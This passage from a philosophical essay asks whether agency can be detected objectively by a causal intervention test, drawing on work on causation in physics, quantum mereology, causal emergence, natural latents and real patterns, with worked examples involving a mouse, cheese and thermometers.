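Barandiaran and colleagues tried to avoid that decision by requiring, in their original definition, that a system define its own individuality. They consider even very simple protocells a good example. Abel and colleagues require only that the system have a boundary, so their point about individuality doesn't apply directly to this stricter condition. The stricter condition would probably exclude thermostats and most AI systems, because people determine where those systems end.

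According to Ohmura and colleagues, the stricter condition is meant to avoid an infinite regress. If an outside agent had to draw the boundary, that agent would presumably need another agent to draw its boundary, and so on. But a reference frame doesn't need anyone to draw it. For example, a train moves relative to the ground whether or not anyone is watching.

Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency* (2025), take a more radical position than Abel and colleagues. They argue that agency is something people attribute to one another, partly by holding one another to account, rather than a property of an individual. On this view, thermostats could become agents if people started to hold them responsible for cold rooms. A causal test on the thermostats would still give the same results, so someone can accept that those results depend on a frame without accepting Timaite and Castelle's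 position.

Modellers may also be able to limit the choice of frame without finding a single correct one. In *Substantive Agency and Computational Non-Anticipability*, a paper about free will, Clech (2026) requires modellers to fix their causal description independently of what the agent ends up doing. The description must also stay stable when irrelevant details change. A rule like this would stop modellers from choosing a frame to get the verdict they want, but two honest modellers could still start with different frames.

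### Choosing the frame that predicts best

Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame, but they suggest that a principle could come from Dennett's argument that some systems are easiest to understand as agents. A formal version of this idea could select frames by their predictive or explanatory power. Jørgensen and colleagues apply a similar standard when they treat a country as an agent if doing so predicts its pollution well.

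This principle doesn't determine what to predict. Each of the thermometer's frames can predict its own variables, so somebody has to decide which variables matter before comparing the frames.

The choice between a model with an agent and one without can also depend on how people measure errors. Suppose the model with an agent predicts the results of nine interventions out of ten exactly and is wrong by 10 on the other, while the model without an agent is wrong by 2 every time. The model with the agent has a lower average error (1 against 2) but a higher average squared error (10 against 4). If the intervention it gets wrong came up three times in ten, it would also have the higher average error, at 3 against 2. Jørgensen and colleagues think the right way to measure an approximate match depends on the context.

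The best frame can also depend on whether the goal is prediction or explanation. The two models of the actor-critic normally predict its actions equally well, but only the detailed model, which has two agents, explains where those actions come from.

Finally, the principle needs to account for the effort of using a model. With unlimited computing power, a model of every molecule in a mouse should predict its movements at least as well as a model of what the mouse wants. Accuracy alone would then never be a reason to treat the mouse as an agent. The case for doing so depends on how much accuracy people will give up for a simpler model, and Abel and colleagues don't propose a way to decide how much.

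## Whether fundamental physics supplies the causes and parts the test needs

A modeller who doesn't want to choose a frame could try starting from physics. The modeller would record what is at every place, rather than guess what an agent might do or want, and then use the test to find the agents. The reader who proposed the three policies with fixed weights also considered this idea, using a game world like Minecraft in which AI players move around. The frame has one variable for each place in that world, such as the colour there.

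No place is an agent, because the players move between places. The reader guessed that the test would still label everything an agent, and the example of the mouse on the ice shows how this could happen. When the frame contained only the mouse's position and the cheese, the test labelled the position a decision. The position records only whether the mouse is in the right-hand square, so in a larger grid, any square the mouse might enter could get the same label.

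The mouse's position is a more useful variable, but it is a function of all the squares. A grid of 100 squares, each either empty or occupied, has about 10³⁰ possible states, and only 100 of them contain exactly one mouse. To change the position, an experimenter must empty one square and fill another at the same time, since changing a single square would delete the mouse or add a second one. A modeller who uses this variable has already decided which patterns in the grid count as a mouse.

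The game grid also leaves out whatever controls the players. A full physical description would include it, because a brain consists of the same kinds of particles as everything else. But an experimenter could run the test on that description only if it contained causes, which the arrows represent, and separate parts, which the variables represent. It isn't obvious that the fundamental laws provide either.

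### Laws that relate whole states

In *On the Notion of Cause, with Applications to the Free-Will Problem* (1913), the philosopher Bertrand Russell called the law of causality "a relic of a bygone age". Putting a penny in a ticket machine doesn't guarantee a ticket, because an earthquake could strike before the ticket comes out. Including the surroundings in the cause makes the guarantee stronger. But a cause that includes the entire environment will almost certainly never occur twice, so a law about what follows it would be useless.

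Russell argued that advanced sciences use equations instead of causes, and that these equations relate the state of a whole system at different times. If bodies attract each other by gravity, their positions at any two moments can be used to calculate their positions at every other moment, earlier or later. The same is true of a ball thrown upwards. Its height after t seconds is a + bt − 5t² metres, with gravity rounded to 10 metres per second squared. If the ball is at 0 metres at the start and 20 metres after 2 seconds, then a is 0 and b is 20, so it will be at 15 metres after 3 seconds. Someone who knew only the heights at 2 and 3 seconds could use the same formula to work out that the ball started at 0. The formula doesn't mark the earlier heights as causes or the later ones as effects.

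Judea Pearl's lecture *The Art and Science of Cause and Effect* shows why this matters for interventions. The equations Y = 2X and Z = Y + 1 could describe a device that doubles X to get Y and then adds 1 to get Z. Setting Y to 0 replaces the first equation, so Z becomes 1 and X doesn't change. But the same equations could describe a device in which Z determines Y and Y determines X. In that device, setting Y to 0 makes X equal to 0 and doesn't change Z. The algebra is the same for both devices, so an experimenter can't tell from it which equation to replace.

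In *Causation as Folk Science*, the philosopher of science John Norton (2003) presents a dilemma for anyone who thinks that cause and effect are fundamental. Either a principle of causality restricts the content of scientific theories, or it is an empty label. If it does restrict them, history counts against it, because new theories have broken every substantial restriction that people have proposed.

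One of Norton's examples uses only Newton's laws. A small mass rests at the top of a frictionless dome, which has a shape chosen so that the mass's distance r from the top, in suitable units, obeys:

d²r/dt² = √r

The mass can stay at the top forever, or it can stay there until some time T and then slide off, with r = (t − T)⁴/144. Both solutions satisfy the equation at every moment, for any value of T. Nothing sets the mass moving, and Newton's laws give no probabilities for when it will move. In Kenton and colleagues' models, a mechanism must specify at least the probabilities of a variable's values given its parents, so Newton's laws alone don't supply a mechanism for this mass. The case has little practical importance, since no real dome is perfectly smooth, but it shows that even familiar laws don't always supply the mechanisms these models need.

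Norton thinks talk of causes still has value because, in suitable conditions, the world behaves as if causes were fundamental. He thinks causes are as real as caloric, the fluid physicists once took heat to be. Heat isn't a fluid, but it behaves like one that can't be created or destroyed as long as none of it turns into other forms of energy, as when it spreads along a metal bar. Similarly, a mouse's response to moving cheese could be a reliable causal pattern even if causes don't appear in the laws governing its particles.

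Some philosophers think this leaves physics with too few causes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, Mathias Frisch argued in 2014 that classical theories such as electromagnetism make extensive use of causal ideas, and that causal graphs and interventions capture them well. The entry describes the question as unresolved.

### Interventions from outside

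Pearl explains the missing causes by arguing that interventions come from outside a model. If a model covers the whole universe, "causality disappears because interventions disappear", since nothing is left outside it to intervene. Scientists normally study part of the universe and treat the rest as background, and interventions can come from that background.

Suppose a physical model covered every particle in a sealed laboratory, including those of the mouse, the cheese and the experimenter. Moving the cheese would then be an event that follows from earlier states, not an intervention. The mechanisms would be the laws of physics, so an experimenter would have to change a law of physics to change a mechanism. These laws are the same wherever the cheese is, and learning to go left would change the state of the mouse's brain but not the laws governing it. No mechanism would respond to any other,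 so the test would find no agent.

The two physical frames therefore fail in opposite ways. A grid that omits the players' controls can make decisions appear wherever a player might go, while a complete physical model contains no decisions.

Pearl also claims that what a model leaves out determines the direction of cause and effect. His example is a drawing by Descartes of a person looking at an object and moving a hand. If the model covers only the object, the hand's movement causes a ray of light to change its angle. If it covers only the brain, the light causes the hand to move. But these two models are compatible, because the hand affects the light and the light then affects what the hand does next. A model with separate variables for successive moments could contain both causal arrows.

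James Woodward has developed Pearl's point into a defence of causal claims about ordinary things. As Reutlinger explains in *Can Interventionists be Neo-Russellians?*, Woodward argues that biology, psychology and similar sciences study open systems, which have an environment that can act on them. Causal claims make sense for such systems, but not for a closed system such as the whole universe. This would explain why causes are common in those sciences but seem to be absent from fundamental physics.

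On this view, causal claims can still be objective. In an earlier version of the encyclopedia entry, Woodward points out that an intervention doesn't need a person. A landslide that blocked the mouse's path in the right way would count as one. The intervention also doesn't have to be something anyone could carry out. Perhaps no physical process could move the moon without also disturbing the tides in some other way, but Newton's theory still determines how the tides would change if the moon alone were moved.

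The later version distinguishes two ideas of intervention, which give different results in physics. The first allows a modeller to set any variable to any value and calculate what follows. The second requires that the change be possible in some meaningful sense. For example, two particles that once interacted can have linked spins, however far apart they are. Under the first idea, one particle's spin counts as a cause of the other's. Most physicists deny this, because nobody can use one particle to control the other. The agent test needs the second, stricter idea, because a system can adapt only to changes that actually happen to it.

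Reutlinger raises several objections to the argument from open systems. One is that it is circular, because an open system is by definition one that outside causes can affect. Another is that interventions on a closed universe are at least logically possible, since one can imagine an extra particle entering a universe that obeys Newton's laws and work out what would happen next.

Another objection is that the laws support conclusions about the past just as well as conclusions about the future. Suppose the ball had been at 25 metres after 2 seconds instead of 20, with the same velocity. Running the formula backwards shows that it would have started at 5 metres instead of 0. The possibility of changing a state therefore isn't enough to make earlier states its causes and later states its effects. An experimenter who moves the cheese assumes that only later behaviour can change.

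Reutlinger describes a different way to explain this direction. It combines laws that work equally well forwards and backwards in time with the assumptions that the universe began in a state of very low entropy, or disorder, and that every detailed arrangement compatible with that state was equally likely. Together, these explain why heat flows from hot things to cold ones. Some philosophers think they also explain why causes come before effects. If so, physics supplies a direction for the arrows, but only for systems with very many particles, such as mice and computers.

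Reutlinger also notes that Pearl was interested in how researchers discover causes, whereas Woodward wants to explain what causal claims mean. The argument from open systems is more convincing for Pearl's purpose, which the agent test shares, because someone has to be outside the system to change it.

For Norton, a mechanism intervention belongs to an approximate model of a restricted situation, because the fundamental laws contain no separate mechanisms to change. For Woodward, it is an ordinary intervention on an open system, and there is a fact about how the mouse would respond even if nobody ever moves the cheese. Both can accept the mouse experiment, but someone must first say which part of the world is the system, and physics may not settle that either.

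### Dividing a whole into parts

Two coins illustrate the difficulty. Their four possible results are usually described with one variable for each coin, but they can be described equally well with one variable for the first coin and another for whether the two coins match. Suppose someone glues the coins together so that they always show the same face. The two variables in the first description are then perfectly correlated, while those in the second are independent, because the coins match whatever the first one shows.

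Quantum theory allows many more ways of dividing a system. A quantum bit, or qubit, has two basic states, 0 and 1, and can also be in a combination of them. Two qubits together have four basic states: 00, 01, 10 and 11. In the combination (00 + 11)/√2, neither qubit has a definite state of its own, and physicists call the two entangled.

The same system can also be described with these four basic states, each divided by √2:

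| | Plus | Minus |
|---|---|---|
| **Old qubits agree** | 00 + 11 | 00 − 11 |
| **Old qubits differ** | 01 + 10 | 01 − 10 |

The rows can serve as the two states of one new qubit, and the columns as the two states of another. The entangled state is then "agree, plus", so each new qubit has a definite state and the two are not entangled. The same change of variables can also turn an unentangled state into an entangled one. If the first old qubit is in an equal combination of 0 and 1 and the second is in state 0, the new qubits are entangled even though the old ones are not.

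When physicists build a large system out of smaller ones, the smaller systems provide an obvious way to divide it. *Realism and Ontology in Quantum Mechanics and String Theory* (2025) points out that a system they treat as a whole from the start comes with no such division. The physicist Wojciech Zurek found it "far from clear" how to define systems given only the state space of everything and its dynamics. Zurek later assumed as an axiom that systems exist, as Fields (2012) recounts in *Consistent quantum mechanics admits no mereotopology*.

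### Whether the dynamics pick out a division

One hope is that the laws look simple under only one division of a system into parts. In quantum theory, the Hamiltonian determines a system's possible energies and how its state changes over time. The Hamiltonians physicists use normally contain only interactions among a few parts at a time, a property called locality in this context. Cotler, Penington and Ranard asked in *Locality from the Spectrum* (2017) whether someone could work out the parts from the list of energies alone.

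Most Hamiltonians have no division into parts that makes them local. For ten qubits, a Hamiltonian with interactions between at most two qubits depends on 436 numbers: 1 for the overall energy, 3 for each qubit and 9 for each of the 45 pairs. These are too few to produce every possible list of the ten qubits' 1,024 energies. Cotler and colleagues argue that a Hamiltonian that does have a local division usually has only one.

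Cotler and colleagues proved that if at least one local Hamiltonian of a given size has a unique local division, then almost all of them do, provided each interaction involves few enough parts. They didn't prove in general that such a Hamiltonian exists, but they supported this assumption with computer simulations of small systems. One known exception to uniqueness is a row of magnets, each interacting with its neighbours and with an outside field. A physicist can describe the row using variables for the individual magnets or variables for whether neighbours agree, and the interactions involve at most two parts in either description.

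Ovidiu Cristinel Stoica (2024), in *Does the Hamiltonian determine the tensor product structure and the 3d space?*, argues that any method of dividing a system into parts based only on its energies gives infinitely many divisions. Many transformations leave the Hamiltonian unchanged but mix up the parts. For example, letting the system evolve for an hour doesn't change its Hamiltonian, but it generally turns the original parts into different ones. The Hamiltonian has the same form in terms of either set of parts, so it gives no reason to prefer the original set.

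There are always transformations that preserve the Hamiltonian but change the division into subsystems. For ten qubits, at least 1,024 independent transformations preserve the Hamiltonian and can be made in any order. At most 11 transformations of this kind preserve the division into qubits, so some of the 1,024 must change it.

Soulas, Franzmann and Di Biagio (2025) argue in *On the emergence of preferred structures in quantum theory* that Cotler and colleagues' result is compatible with Stoica's because the two use different ideas of uniqueness. Cotler and colleagues count two divisions as the same if the Hamiltonian has the same form in both, while Stoica counts them as different. Similarly, the three side lengths of a triangle determine its shape but not where it lies on a page.

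Soulas and colleagues also prove that a Hamiltonian and a state together can pick out exactly one division into parts, at least for systems with a finite number of basic states. The state provides a reference point for locating the division. This result contradicts a claim in Stoica's *3D-Space and the preferred basis cannot uniquely emerge from the quantum structure* (2021).

Using the state in this way makes it hard to identify agents, because a rule that uses only the relations between the state and the Hamiltonian will pick out parts that change along with the state. The state will then always look the same in terms of those parts, so a mouse would never appear to move, let alone adapt. A modeller could avoid this by keeping the parts that the rule picks out at one moment, but would then have to choose the moment.

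Other researchers look for parts that behave like everyday objects. In *Quantum Mereology* (2020), Carroll and Singh start with a Hamiltonian and an initial state and search for a division into a system and its environment in which the system behaves almost classically. Such a division is closer to what an experimenter with a mouse needs. But in *A Search for Classical Subsystems in Quantum Worlds* (2024), Adil, Rudolph and colleagues look for cases in which a single Hamiltonian has several divisions with nearly classical parts, so this standard may not pick out a unique division either.

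A division that depends on the Hamiltonian creates a problem for the agent test. *Mereological Quantum Phase Transitions* (2025) studies a rule that selects the division in which information spreads least between the parts. At certain points, a small change in the Hamiltonian greatly changes the selected division. In a small quantum system, a mechanism intervention would often change the Hamiltonian, for example by strengthening an outside field. If the experimenter then divided the system again by the same rule, the parts might be different, and there would be no single decision rule to compare before and after the intervention.

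### From parts to agents

The division into parts can affect which events come first. In *Causality from the spectrum*, Kushwaha, Loizeau and colleagues (2026) study quantum processes that connect two laboratories without fixing which one acts first. In one game, each laboratory has to guess a random bit held by the other. If one laboratory acts first, it has no information about the other's bit, so they can't both be right more than half the time. Some processes that quantum theory appears to permit would let both guess correctly up to about 57% of the time, which rules out any definite order.

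Kushwaha and colleagues show that dividing some of these processes into different laboratories can restore the causal order. The new laboratories mix the inputs and outputs of the original ones, so this doesn't show that one of the original laboratories acted first. They also find that in the limit of very large systems, randomly chosen processes have a division that gives them a nearly definite causal order. They suggest that a preferred set of agents could emerge from complexity in this way.

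However, an "agent" in their work is only an input paired with an output. It doesn't need to have a goal or adapt, so a rock that warms up in the sun could qualify. Kenton and colleagues' test requires much more. A preferred division of this kind would supply places where something could act and an order in which to draw the arrows, but not a decision or a utility.

The same would be true if physicists agreed on a single division of the world into local parts. That agreement would settle which detailed variables exist and which of them interact directly, and it would rule out frames that mix distant parts without a physical reason. But a 20-gram mouse contains roughly 2 × 10²⁴ atoms, and it exchanges some of them with its surroundings whenever it breathes. No fixed collection of atoms is the mouse, just as no fixed square in the grid is. Its choice to go left is a pattern in the motion of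 many atoms, and an enormous number of different arrangements of atoms count as getting the cheese.

A modeller would therefore have to turn the physical variables into coarser ones before the test could find an agent. Jørgensen and colleagues' conditions could exclude some of the resulting descriptions as unfaithful, but many would remain. The thermometer's three frames, for instance, all describe the same atoms in the blueprint, the device and the people who read it, and a perfect list of those atoms wouldn't determine whether the model should include the blueprint. That choice would depend on the modeller's purpose, unless it could be settled by some method of ranking levels of description.

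## Whether one scale of description is objectively best

A method for ranking descriptions could settle a dispute between two frames if it ranked one higher regardless of the modeller's interests. It could also rule out misleading frames, such as the one in which a lamp seems to adapt. Researchers have proposed criteria based on how reliably causes produce effects, what different observers can agree on, what is easy to predict, and what the system itself keeps track of.

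### Reliable and distinctive effects

Erik Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi argued in 2013 that a coarse description can capture causes better than a detailed one. *Quantifying emergent complexity* (Hoel, 2026) gives the example of a thermostat that reads 20°C. Someone who knew the state of every particle in the room could predict the reading, but many other arrangements of particles would have produced the same one. The reading depends on the room's temperature, so the temperature seems a better answer to what caused it.

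The 2013 theory compares descriptions using a measure called effective information, which Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, explains in detail. An experimenter puts the system into each of its possible states equally often and records the next state. Effective information is the number of bits that the starting state reveals about the next one:

EI = H(next state) − H(next state | starting state)

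Here H is entropy, which measures uncertainty. The score is high when each state reliably leads to one next state and different states lead to different ones.

Suppose a system has four states. From state 1, 2 or 3, it moves at random to one of those three, each with probability 1/3. If it is in state 4, it stays there. When the experimenter starts it in each state a quarter of the time, all four next states are equally likely, so the uncertainty about the next state is 2 bits. Knowing the starting state removes all of this uncertainty for state 4, but leaves log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits, for the others:

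EI = 2 − 0.75 × 1.585 ≈ 0.81 bits

States 1, 2 and 3 can be grouped into a single state A, with the remaining state called B. A then always leads to A, and B always leads to B. If the experimenter starts the system in A half the time and in B half the time, the effective information is 1 bit. Hoel calls an increase like this causal emergence, and by this criterion the two-state description is better.

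The grouped description's advantage grows with the number of random states. With 999 random states and one fixed state, the detailed description would score only 0.011 bits, while the grouped one would still score 1. But no grouping can score higher than the detailed description if every detailed state always leads to a different next state. If the fundamental laws worked this way, the most detailed description would be the best. Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, replies that only a model of the whole universe could be free of such uncertainty, and agrees with Pearl that such a model would contain no causes.

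### Where the extra information comes from

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thinks the increase comes from comparing two different experiments. Aaronson, in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, points out that equal frequencies for the detailed states usually give unequal frequencies for the coarse ones. In the four-state example, the system starts in state 4 a quarter of the time in one experiment and half the time in the other. If both descriptions use the same experiment, with the remaining starts shared equally among states 1, 2 and 3, the difference disappears:

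| How often the system starts in state 4 | Detailed description | Grouped description |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the time | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
| Half the time | 1 bit | 1 bit |

When the frequencies match, a coarse description can never give more information than a detailed one, because anyone who knows the detailed state can work out the coarse state.

Eberhardt and Lee (*Causal Emergence*, 2022) also object to the equal frequencies, which they consider external to the system. A related problem is that Hoel defines a coarse intervention as an equal mixture of detailed ones. If an experimenter records only whether the mouse on the ice moves, making it "move" would then mean sending it left half the time and right half the time, giving it a 50% chance of cheese. This removes the ambiguity about the effect of moving, but only because the definition sets the proportions of left and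 right.

*Causal Emergence* also raises the objection that the order of simplifying steps can matter. Suppose a system always goes from state 1 to state 2, then to state 3, where it stays. Group states 1 and 2 into A. A system set to A is equally likely to start in either state, so it has a 50% chance of still being in A after one step. Applying this coarse rule twice gives a 25% chance after two steps. In the detailed model the chance is zero, because the system reaches state 3 within two steps from either starting point. Effective information happens to be lower for this grouping, but the measure doesn't by itself exclude groupings that behave this way. Hoel's 2025 theory adds a check that removes them.

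In *a primer on causal emergence*, Hoel responds that Aaronson misunderstood the theory. In *Engineering Emergence*, Jansma and Hoel (2025) defend equal frequencies by comparing them to a randomised trial. Someone testing a light switch compares "up" with "down" without weighting the positions by how many arrangements of atoms produce each. They argue that if the coarse-level frequencies had to follow from the detailed-level ones, the coarse experiment would no longer independently test what the switch does.

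This is a good reason to test a switch in both positions equally often, but a weaker reason to rank descriptions by the results, because the score still depends on how someone has divided the system into states. Suppose a closer look showed that state 4 was really three states, and that the system moved at random among these as well. The detailed description would then have six states and score log₂ 6 − log₂ 3 = 1 bit, the same as the grouped description, whose apparent advantage would disappear. *A Law of Emergence* (2025) claims that systems with local interactions have the most effective information per block at an intermediate scale, but it also gives the coarse states equal frequencies, so the same objection applies.

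Hoel also replies that coarse descriptions can do better without this assumption. *Consilience in Causation* reports gains at coarser scales for over a dozen measures of causation, under varied assumptions, and finds that effective information is the most conservative of these measures. The 2025 theory replaces effective information with a new score, the information divided by the maximum possible for that number of states. In the four-state example, if the system starts in state 4 a quarter of the time, both descriptions give 0.81 bits, which is 41% of the 2-bit maximum for four states but 81% of the 1-bit maximum for two. The coarse description still scores higher when the frequencies match, but only because the new score divides by a smaller maximum when there are fewer states.

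### Several contributing scales

The 2025 theory also no longer assumes that only one scale matters. Jansma and Hoel compare every possible grouping of a system's states and keep those that score higher than all the more detailed groupings beneath them. With equal frequencies at each scale, they keep five of the 15 descriptions of the four-state system. The original description scores 0.41, the three that merge two of the random states each score 0.58, and the one that merges all three scores 1.

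A modeller who wants a single answer can still choose the grouping with the highest score. However, Jansma and Hoel assume that the most detailed description and all its probabilities are given, so two modellers who start with different detailed variables may get different rankings.

Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining*, define emergence as an improvement in some chosen property when a modeller moves to a coarser description. A description can be optimal only relative to that property and to the coarse-grainings the modeller allows, and several descriptions may be optimal. In one of their examples, replacing an 81-cornered shape with a 9-cornered one improves one measure of symmetry and worsens another.

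*Identifying Agentic Substructures via Causal Emergence and Graph Learning* (2026), a working draft, nevertheless proposes looking for agents at the scale with the most effective information. It argues, but doesn't prove, that natural selection favours systems that control their own futures and that the boundaries of such systems form at this scale.

The mouse on the ice shows how the proposal could go wrong. With the usual 75% chance of not slipping, and each value of the cause set half the time, the three two-variable frames have these scores:

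| Frame | Cheese on the right 90% of the time | Cheese on the right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Choice and cheese | 0.12 bits | 0.01 bits |
| Choice and position | 0.19 bits | 0.19 bits |
| Position and cheese | 0.53 bits | 0.03 bits |

When the cheese is on the right 90% of the time, the highest-scoring frame is the one in which the causal test labels the mouse's position a decision, even though the mouse can't fully control it. When the cheese is on the right 60% of the time, the highest-scoring frame leaves out the cheese. The causal test involves changing this percentage, so an experimenter who always used the highest-scoring frame might have to switch frames during the test.

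The measure does better with the two mice whose adaptation doesn't show in their totals. On ordinary ice, the arrow from choices to positions scores 0.38 bits when the frame has separate variables for each mouse and 0.26 bits when it has only totals, so the frame in which the test finds the agents scores higher. But the measure can't settle whether the thermometer is a decision or a utility. If blueprints and thermometers come only in Celsius and Fahrenheit and nobody makes mistakes, the two-variable frames for these two readings both score 1 bit.

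In *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns*, Dewhurst (2020) questions whether a higher score reveals anything about the system. Any intervention on a coarse state is also an intervention on the detailed states beneath it, so the coarse description adds no new causal power. Dewhurst writes that "nothing has changed other than our way of describing the system". On this view, effective information can still identify descriptions useful for prediction and control, but there may be more than one such description.

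### Variables that different observers can share

Another approach is to look for variables that any observer's model would have to include in some form. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) considers two observers, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions but explain them with different latent variables, which they infer rather than observe. The paper asks when Alice can be certain that her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever variable Bob uses.

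The answer is that Alice's variable must meet two conditions, which make it a natural latent:

- Mediation: once someone knows the variable, the parts of the system give no further information about each other.
- Redundancy: each part is enough on its own to determine the variable.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is an example. Any large chunk of the gas is enough to determine the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the motion of molecules in one chunk gives no information about the motion of molecules in a distant chunk.

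Wentworth and Lorell require Bob's variable to meet the mediation condition too, so it must contain all the information the parts share. Alice's variable can be recovered from each part, so it is part of this shared information, and Bob's variable determines it.

They also prove that no weaker conditions would guarantee a translation. Suppose the system has two parts. Bob could use a complete description of the first part as his latent variable, because the second part can't add anything to that description. Alice's variable would then have to be recoverable from the first part alone. Bob could equally have used the second part, so her variable must be recoverable from each part alone, which is the redundancy condition.

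If both observers use natural latents, each can translate the other's variable, whereas the mouse's frames allow translation only from larger to smaller. The theorems also hold approximately when the conditions are nearly met.

A suitable variable doesn't always exist. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times. The bias explains everything the two batches have in common, but neither batch reveals it exactly. For two parts, an exact natural latent exists only if each part determines some shared quantity and the parts are independent given that quantity.

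Requiring variables to be natural latents would exclude some misleading frames. In the example of the lamp that seems to adapt, the two switches are independent, so the number that are on can't be recovered from either switch alone. That number is therefore not a natural latent.

Natural latents also help with the example of the two mice. Suppose an observer records the mice's choices while the ice and the cheese vary from one period to the next. The number of mice heading right is always one, and knowing this number doesn't make their choices independent, because either mouse's direction still reveals the other's. The natural latent is which mouse went right. An experimenter who used this variable would see it change when the cheese moved.

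But if the ice and the cheese never varied during the observations, each mouse would always go the same way. A constant would then meet both conditions, and the observer would have no reason to record which mouse went right. Natural latents depend on the probabilities of the observations, and the causal test changes those probabilities. An observer preparing for the test therefore has to decide which changes to include.

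Wentworth and Lorell also assume that the observers agree on the probabilities of the observables and on how to divide them into parts. If the two glued coins are divided into the first coin and the second coin, the face they share is a natural latent. If they are divided into the first coin and whether the two coins match, the second part never varies, so the only natural latent is a constant. People who accept the theorem can therefore still disagree about the natural latents if they disagree about the parts.

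People who agree completely about the parts could still disagree about whether a model of a thermometer should include its blueprint. The type of thermometer could be a natural latent because someone can read it from either the scale or the box, and the design could be one because every copy of the blueprint shows it. Both variables could then pass the test, but that wouldn't settle whether the blueprint belongs in the model.

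### Patterns that are worth their cost

Daniel Dennett's 1991 paper "Real Patterns" offers a way to compare descriptions by their simplicity and accuracy. A pattern is real if using it gives better predictions for the effort than recording every detail. James Ladyman and Don Ross later gave a more exact definition, which Dewhurst quotes. A real pattern must support predictions from at least one physically possible perspective and describe something more efficiently than a point-by-point record does. There must also be something that nobody with such a perspective could track without using the pattern.

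Whether one description is shorter than another is an objective question, but the answer depends on what the description has to cover. Suppose a mouse can see its cheese, which is on the right in 75% of 1,000 rounds. The mouse goes to the cheese 90% of the time, so it goes right in 70% of rounds. One observer describes it as going right 70% of the time, and another as going to the cheese 90% of the time. Leaving aside the few bits needed to state each rule, a complete record would take about this many bits:

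| What the record has to cover | Using "goes right 70% of the time" | Using "goes to the cheese 90% of the time" |
|---|---|---|
| The mouse's moves, for someone who already knows where the cheese was | 880 | 470 |
| The mouse's moves, for someone who doesn't know where the cheese was | 880 | 1,280 |
| The mouse's moves and the cheese's locations | 1,690 | 1,280 |

A point-by-point record of the moves would take 1,000 bits. Someone who already knows where the cheese was can therefore save space with either description, though only one suggests that the mouse has a goal. Someone who doesn't know does better with the description that leaves out the cheese. Both patterns can be real at once, because Ladyman and Ross's definition doesn't require a pattern to give the shortest description available.

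Interventions give some reason to prefer the pattern that includes the cheese. If the experimenter puts the cheese on the left in 75% of rounds, the mouse will go right only 30% of the time, but it will still go to the cheese 90% of the time. The cheese pattern still predicts well after this change, while the pattern based only on direction does not. This matters to anyone who plans to move the cheese, but not to someone who only needs to know how often a mouse goes right under present conditions.

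Dewhurst suggests that effective information could be a formal method for finding real patterns. Using it this way would revive the arguments about starting frequencies. It would also leave open how to account for the time and resources that measurements and calculations require, which differ for a person, a laboratory and a computer. The philosopher Holly Andersen, whom Dewhurst cites, defends the objectivity of patterns but accepts that different interests can lead people to divide the world into different patterns.

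### Variables that the system uses itself

The resources a description requires matter less if the relevant variables are the ones the system itself uses. Jessica Flack proposed in 2017 that the components of many adaptive systems collectively compute coarse properties of the whole and adjust their behaviour in response. Horibe and Suzuki (2025), in *Agency at the Interface*, base an account of agency on a similar idea, distinguishing the coarse variables a system generates from those an observer uses to describe it.

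In their account, an agent compresses detailed states into coarse variables, which then constrain what the details do. For example, the bacterium *E. coli* suppresses its genes for respiration when the temperature rises, because warming has usually come before a loss of oxygen. Temperature matters to the bacterium whether or not a biologist records it. When researchers reversed the usual relationship between temperature and oxygen, the bacteria evolved a weaker response.

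That experiment resembles the causal test because it changed the consequences of a response, and the rule changed in turn. The timescale still matters, since the population's adaptation over generations doesn't show that any one bacterium would have adapted.

The criterion could settle some disputes between frames. A thermometer's designer, unlike the thermometer, uses a blueprint and keeps track of which scale people use. This favours the frame that includes the blueprint, where the thermometer is a chance variable. Evidence about what a mouse's brain represents might likewise show whether the mouse wants the cheese or just likes the warm right-hand square.

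An experimenter would still have to find these variables. Horibe and Suzuki suggest using measures such as effective information, but acknowledge that such measures are evaluations from outside. They therefore separate the measures from the physical mechanisms that realise the variables. To identify those mechanisms, an experimenter must decide which physical details to start from and what counts as summarising them.

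Horibe and Suzuki's own example of a Watt governor shows the problem. The governor controls the speed of a steam engine with spinning arms that rise and close a valve as the engine speeds up. Horibe and Suzuki say that the arms act on the valve directly, so the governor doesn't compress any information and isn't an agent. This makes sense if the detailed variables are the angle of the arms and the position of the valve. But if the detailed variables are the positions of all the atoms in the arms, the angle summarises an enormous number of them and the valve responds to this summary, so the governor does seem to compress information.

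The same system can also appear to use different variables. Braitenberg vehicles are simple machines whose sensors drive their wheels. Suppose each sensor sets the speed of the wheel on the opposite side. If the left and right readings are 6 and 2, the vehicle's average speed is 4, and the difference of 4 between the wheel speeds makes it turn. One observer could say that the vehicle uses the two readings separately, while another could say that it uses their average to set its speed and their difference to steer, and both descriptions would predict every movement.

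The wiring favours the first description, because each wire carries one reading and none carries the difference. This is a fact about the machine, not the observer's interests. But choosing a description this way means treating wires as the relevant parts, which is easier in a machine with two wires than in a brain or a large neural network. Ohmura and colleagues propose that agents have coarse states, such as beliefs and desires, that set targets for feedback control of the physical details. Testing this raises a similar difficulty, because an experimenter would have to identify which physical states count as a target.

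Horibe and Suzuki also require an agent to generate its own organisation. They accept that large language models compress information into coarse states that guide what happens next, but they don't count these models as agents, because designers chose the training objectives. They do count bacteria as agents, although natural selection shaped the rules bacteria follow. This distinction depends on treating evolution as part of the bacterium's own history and training as something done to the model from outside. Someone has to draw that boundary before applying the criterion, just as someone had to decide whether to test the thermostat alone or together with its designers.
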